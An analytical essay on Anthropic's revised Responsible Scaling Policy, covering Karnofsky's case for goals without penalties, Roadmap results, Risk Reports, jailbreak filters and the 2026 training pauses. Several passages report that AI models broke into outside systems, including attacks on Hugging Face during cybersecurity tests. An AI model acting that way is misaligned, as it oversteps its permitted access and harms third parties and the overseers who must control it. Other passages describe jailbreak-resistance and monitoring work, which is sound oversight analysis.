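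Karnofsky says he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models had not crossed a threshold, because crossing one could force a pause. He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result, but he expects a company to assess danger more candidly when it has not imposed excessive penalties on itself for finding any.

Finally, he thinks people work best towards goals that are ambitious but achievable. He says he would run five kilometres faster by trying to beat his own record than by trying to beat the world record.

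His main evidence comes from the ASL-3 work. One of its two parts was making Anthropic's models resist jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. Researchers developed filters called Constitutional Classifiers, largely because of pressure from the policy. Other staff, many of whom had other priorities, then had to build the filters into Anthropic's products, deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and ensure that partners selling access to Claude used the same filters. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have achieved such strong resistance without something very like the RSP, though he is unsure whether it was worth the effort.

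The results for security were mixed. The policy led Anthropic to strengthen its security work, but staff disagreed about what the standard required. Some thought it had to stop even skilled employees with authorised access from stealing model weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought it didn't cover such insiders, and he says Anthropic probably met that lower standard even without its new limits on outgoing data.

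This account comes from someone who helped design both the old policy and the new one. It also does not show that goals work without penalties, because Anthropic did the ASL-3 work under a policy that threatened a pause. Karnofsky replies that the publicly declared goal motivated staff more than the threat did. He expects embarrassment, annoyed managers and poor performance reviews to keep motivating them, but admits that he cannot be confident the Roadmap will work.

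Anthropic later discovered a large gap in the filters he had praised. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), from May 2025 to April 2026 the filters against biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rated and tested models. About 50,000 people had access and exchanged roughly 133 million messages with the models. An internal setting had turned off both the filters and the logs that might have revealed the problem. Anthropic searched the old conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse.

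The gap was still open when Karnofsky published his account in February 2026. The filters may well have resisted jailbreaks where they were running, but contractors did not need a jailbreak. For its first nine months, the gap existed under the old, stricter policy, so a firm requirement had not prevented it.

### The case against goals without penalties

The obvious objection to a public goal is that a company can miss it with little consequence. Anthropic says that falling short would "reflect poorly" on it, but companies that missed their emissions targets in 2020 suffered no measurable harm to their reputations. If finishing a safety project would take 20 engineers away from a profitable product, a company may prefer to accept a little embarrassment.

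Critics also object that Anthropic judges its own work. Zvi Mowshowitz complained that the company promises to make a good argument for its decisions and then decides what counts as one. He thought version 3.0 left almost no meaningful commitments about when to release a model.

A change Anthropic made in May 2026 partly supports this complaint. Its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons had covered models that could "significantly help" capable groups make them, but the new wording requires that a model "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. According to The Next Web, Anthropic said in August that its models might give such groups significant help but did not meet the new threshold. Anthropic would have found it much harder to say that they did not meet the old one.

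Anthropic said that the new wording better reflected the danger it was worried about, and this may be true. But the change is awkward for Karnofsky's argument about honesty. Under version 3.0, crossing the old threshold would have required Anthropic to apply its existing protections to more uses and to recommend policies to governments, but not to pause. Either the company had good technical reasons for the change, or a company can be tempted to move a threshold even when the consequences of crossing it are mild.

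The remaining worry is that rivals will copy only the weaker pledge. Williams and Freund pointed out that many companies had modelled their frameworks on the RSP and might now drop their own pause pledges without publishing goals or risk reports. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped their pledges, but Anthropic's influence on them is uncertain, since OpenAI had adopted its own marginal-risk clause ten months before version 3.0 of the RSP. Karnofsky thinks little is lost, because he does not believe such a policy would make any leading company slow down significantly on its own.

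Williams and Freund hoped that other companies would copy the Roadmap and Risk Reports. In their review of version 3.0, they wrote that no other frontier company gave such a structured explanation of its decisions to go ahead. In August, The Next Web found that no rival had published anything comparable about failures in its own safeguards. The law may narrow this difference. Williams and Freund note that companies must give regulators broadly similar information under SB 53 and the European code of practice, although the summaries sent to California are confidential.

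They disliked the new policy at first and became more positive as they studied it, but they still thought that dropping the pledge made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. By pausing, Anthropic would have warned the world that it took the danger seriously, whereas a report in which it admitted high risk and defended the release would cause less alarm. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they preferred an honest policy to one the company would not follow.

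They also suggested some firm commitments that would place relatively little burden on Anthropic. It could guarantee a minimum number of staff or a minimum budget for its Roadmap goals, and require board approval before releasing models above a certain capability. It could also promise to work with independent reviewers, which might encourage people to set up organisations to do the reviews. A staffing minimum would stop a company from keeping a goal on its website after quietly moving everyone to other work, though it would not guarantee that the project succeeded.

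### The Roadmap's goals after nine months

Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) lists the seven goals the company had closed by late November 2026, with their original wording. Anthropic reported the results below itself.

| Goal | Target date in 2026, unless stated | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Start one to three ambitious security projects | 1 April | Two under way by 2 April |
| Report on how data-retention rules affect safety | 1 April | Finished on 29 March |
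| Plan a small research environment with extreme security | 15 May, later moved to 30 September | "Broadly achieved", with little work on physical security |
| Build a prototype that can confirm which model produced an output | 30 September | Built |
| Publish policy proposals for governments | 1 July | Declared complete on 8 July |
| Check more systematically that Claude follows its published principles | 1 October | Partly done, then retired on 19 October |
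| Find jailbreaks at least as well as outside testers do | 1 January 2027 | Completed on 6 October |

Anthropic says it met five of the seven goals without moving their deadlines. That is a respectable record, but some of the goals were easy. The company had said in advance that it was highly confident it would start the security projects and finish the data report.

The goal about jailbreaks was harder, and Anthropic had only moderate confidence in it. The company built an automated system and compared it with people who had earned rewards for defeating its filters. The system matched or beat the best human attempt in all 24 comparisons, and took a day or two, while the human contests had taken weeks or months. This result is specific, and Anthropic could have failed to achieve it. However, Anthropic ran the comparison itself and tested only filters for biological weapons, although the goal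 had also mentioned chemical weapons.

Anthropic postponed work on a secure research environment ten days before it was due so that staff could concentrate on general security improvements. Karnofsky had hoped that flexible goals would allow this sort of decision, but an outsider would struggle to distinguish it from an excuse for being late.

The retired goal was to check samples of Anthropic's training data for conflicts with Claude's Constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how it wants its models to behave. Anthropic ran the check at first but stopped running it routinely because the check found nothing that other reviews had missed. It also admitted that it had tested its arguments about alignment less extensively than intended. It has not yet replaced the goal, so alignment is the only one of the Roadmap's four subjects without a dated goal of its own.

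On its Roadmap page, Anthropic (2026) lists five goals that are still open, including two policy papers. One paper, due on 15 January 2027, is about controlling the pace of AI development. Anthropic will miss this goal only if it publishes neither a proposal nor an explanation of why it decided against one.

### What the Risk Reports have revealed

Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February 2026. METR reviewed the section on whether AI could automate research and found that the company had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees about whether, in effect, Claude Opus 4.6 could do the job of a junior researcher. METR (2026) thought that reliable answers to such questions were hard to get, and that a model might speed up AI research dangerously before it could fully automate the work. It also noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR's *Updated Review of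 "Risks from automated R&D" section* no longer objected to how Anthropic presented its evidence, but still found the reasoning weak.

The second report, published on 14 August, contained much more unwelcome news. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its filters and corrected its February estimate of the biological risk from "very low" to "low". It made the same change to its estimate of catastrophic harm from misalignment, because models had recently misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. It also revealed that it had a model more capable than any it had released.

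Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, wrote that he had been wrong to be sceptical of Anthropic's risk reports. Anthropic had revealed a lot of information, some of it alarming, that it did not have to disclose. His change of mind carries some weight because he had been so critical of the policy that created the reports. The disclosures are more convincing than a favourable self-assessment, since a company that wanted only to look safe would have left them out.

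Readers still have to trust Anthropic about what it left out. Before publishing the August report, the company asked one of its own models to compare the draft with internal records. It then published the model's criticisms. One was that a section was "more reassuring than the full record supports". Another was that Anthropic had removed all details of an incident the model judged especially informative about alignment. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the report but did not. Mowshowitz thinks it should request one next time.

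### The pauses of summer 2026

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work, though neither seems to have been keeping a promise. After its models attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. Its Preparedness Framework called for halting development at the Critical level until the company had specified suitable safeguards, but OpenAI did not place Astra at that level until 1 September. The rule may have influenced OpenAI's decision even though it had not formally taken effect.

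OpenAI's later pause in training its most capable models also seems to have been temporary, since by mid-November METR was due to examine a new reinforcement-learning run.

Anthropic discovered that its models had broken into outside systems only after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. It began reviewing records of its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, according to a letter from members of Congress published by the Office of Rep. Casar (2026). The earliest incident had taken place in April and gone unnoticed for about three months.

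Anthropic stopped its internal cyber evaluations and paused the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning for several weeks while it built a new monitoring system. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reported that most of the training had resumed, but that some of the riskiest tasks would stay paused until staff had reviewed them or improved the monitor. The RSP did not require these pauses, because Anthropic had dropped its general pledge and its two remaining promises to delay apply only to far more capable models.

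These events show that a company may pause without having promised to. They also give some support to Karnofsky's first step. Anthropic's old pledge depended mainly on what a model could do and whether the matching safeguards were ready, so a poorly isolated test might not have triggered it.

But the pauses were a much easier test than the one the old pledge was written for. They lasted weeks and covered only part of each company's work. OpenAI and Anthropic also stopped at about the same time, which limited how much either could gain on the other. A company that had to pause for a year while its main rival carried on would face far greater pressure to continue.

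Both companies also acted after the harm was done, whereas an if-then commitment is meant to stop work before an accident. Because neither had agreed in advance when work could restart, each decided for itself, and outsiders could do little to check those decisions. The members of Congress complained that Anthropic had refused to give them information they requested, and wanted it to publish a full timeline and all of METR's findings.

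### When a weak statement is informative

A weak statement is informative if it is specific and dated, if someone can check it, and if misreporting the result would hurt the company more than admitting failure. Anthropic's statement that it "would strongly consider pausing" meets none of these conditions. The company's goal on jailbreaks comes much closer to meeting them, because the company named a task, a standard of comparison and a deadline. Outsiders could trust the result more if an independent evaluator repeated the test.

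An accurate weak statement can also stop people from relying on a stronger one. Suppose a government sees no need for a law because it believes that Alder will pause if its next model is dangerous. If Alder says openly that it will pause only if Birch does, the government knows that it may have to act. Karnofsky accepts that regulators might instead conclude, less helpfully, that companies' recommendations are empty talk and no basis for policy. He thinks it is largely true both that companies will not take the most expensive precautions alone and that governments cannot leave the matter to them.

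The law already makes it riskier for a company to lie about a public goal than to miss one. SB 53 bans materially false statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, and investors may also be able to sue over false statements. Neither the ban nor an investor lawsuit would penalise a company merely for missing a target it never promised to meet.

Suppose, with invented figures, that Alder has missed a goal and that admitting it would cost $5 million in lost goodwill. Falsely claiming success would cost $100 million in penalties and lost business if anyone found out. If the chance of exposure is only 2%, the expected cost of lying is $2 million, so a company that cared only about money would lie. If evaluators inside the company raise that chance to 20%, the expected cost rises to $20 million, and admitting the failure is cheaper. Alder is still free to miss the goal, but outsiders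 have more reason to believe its report.
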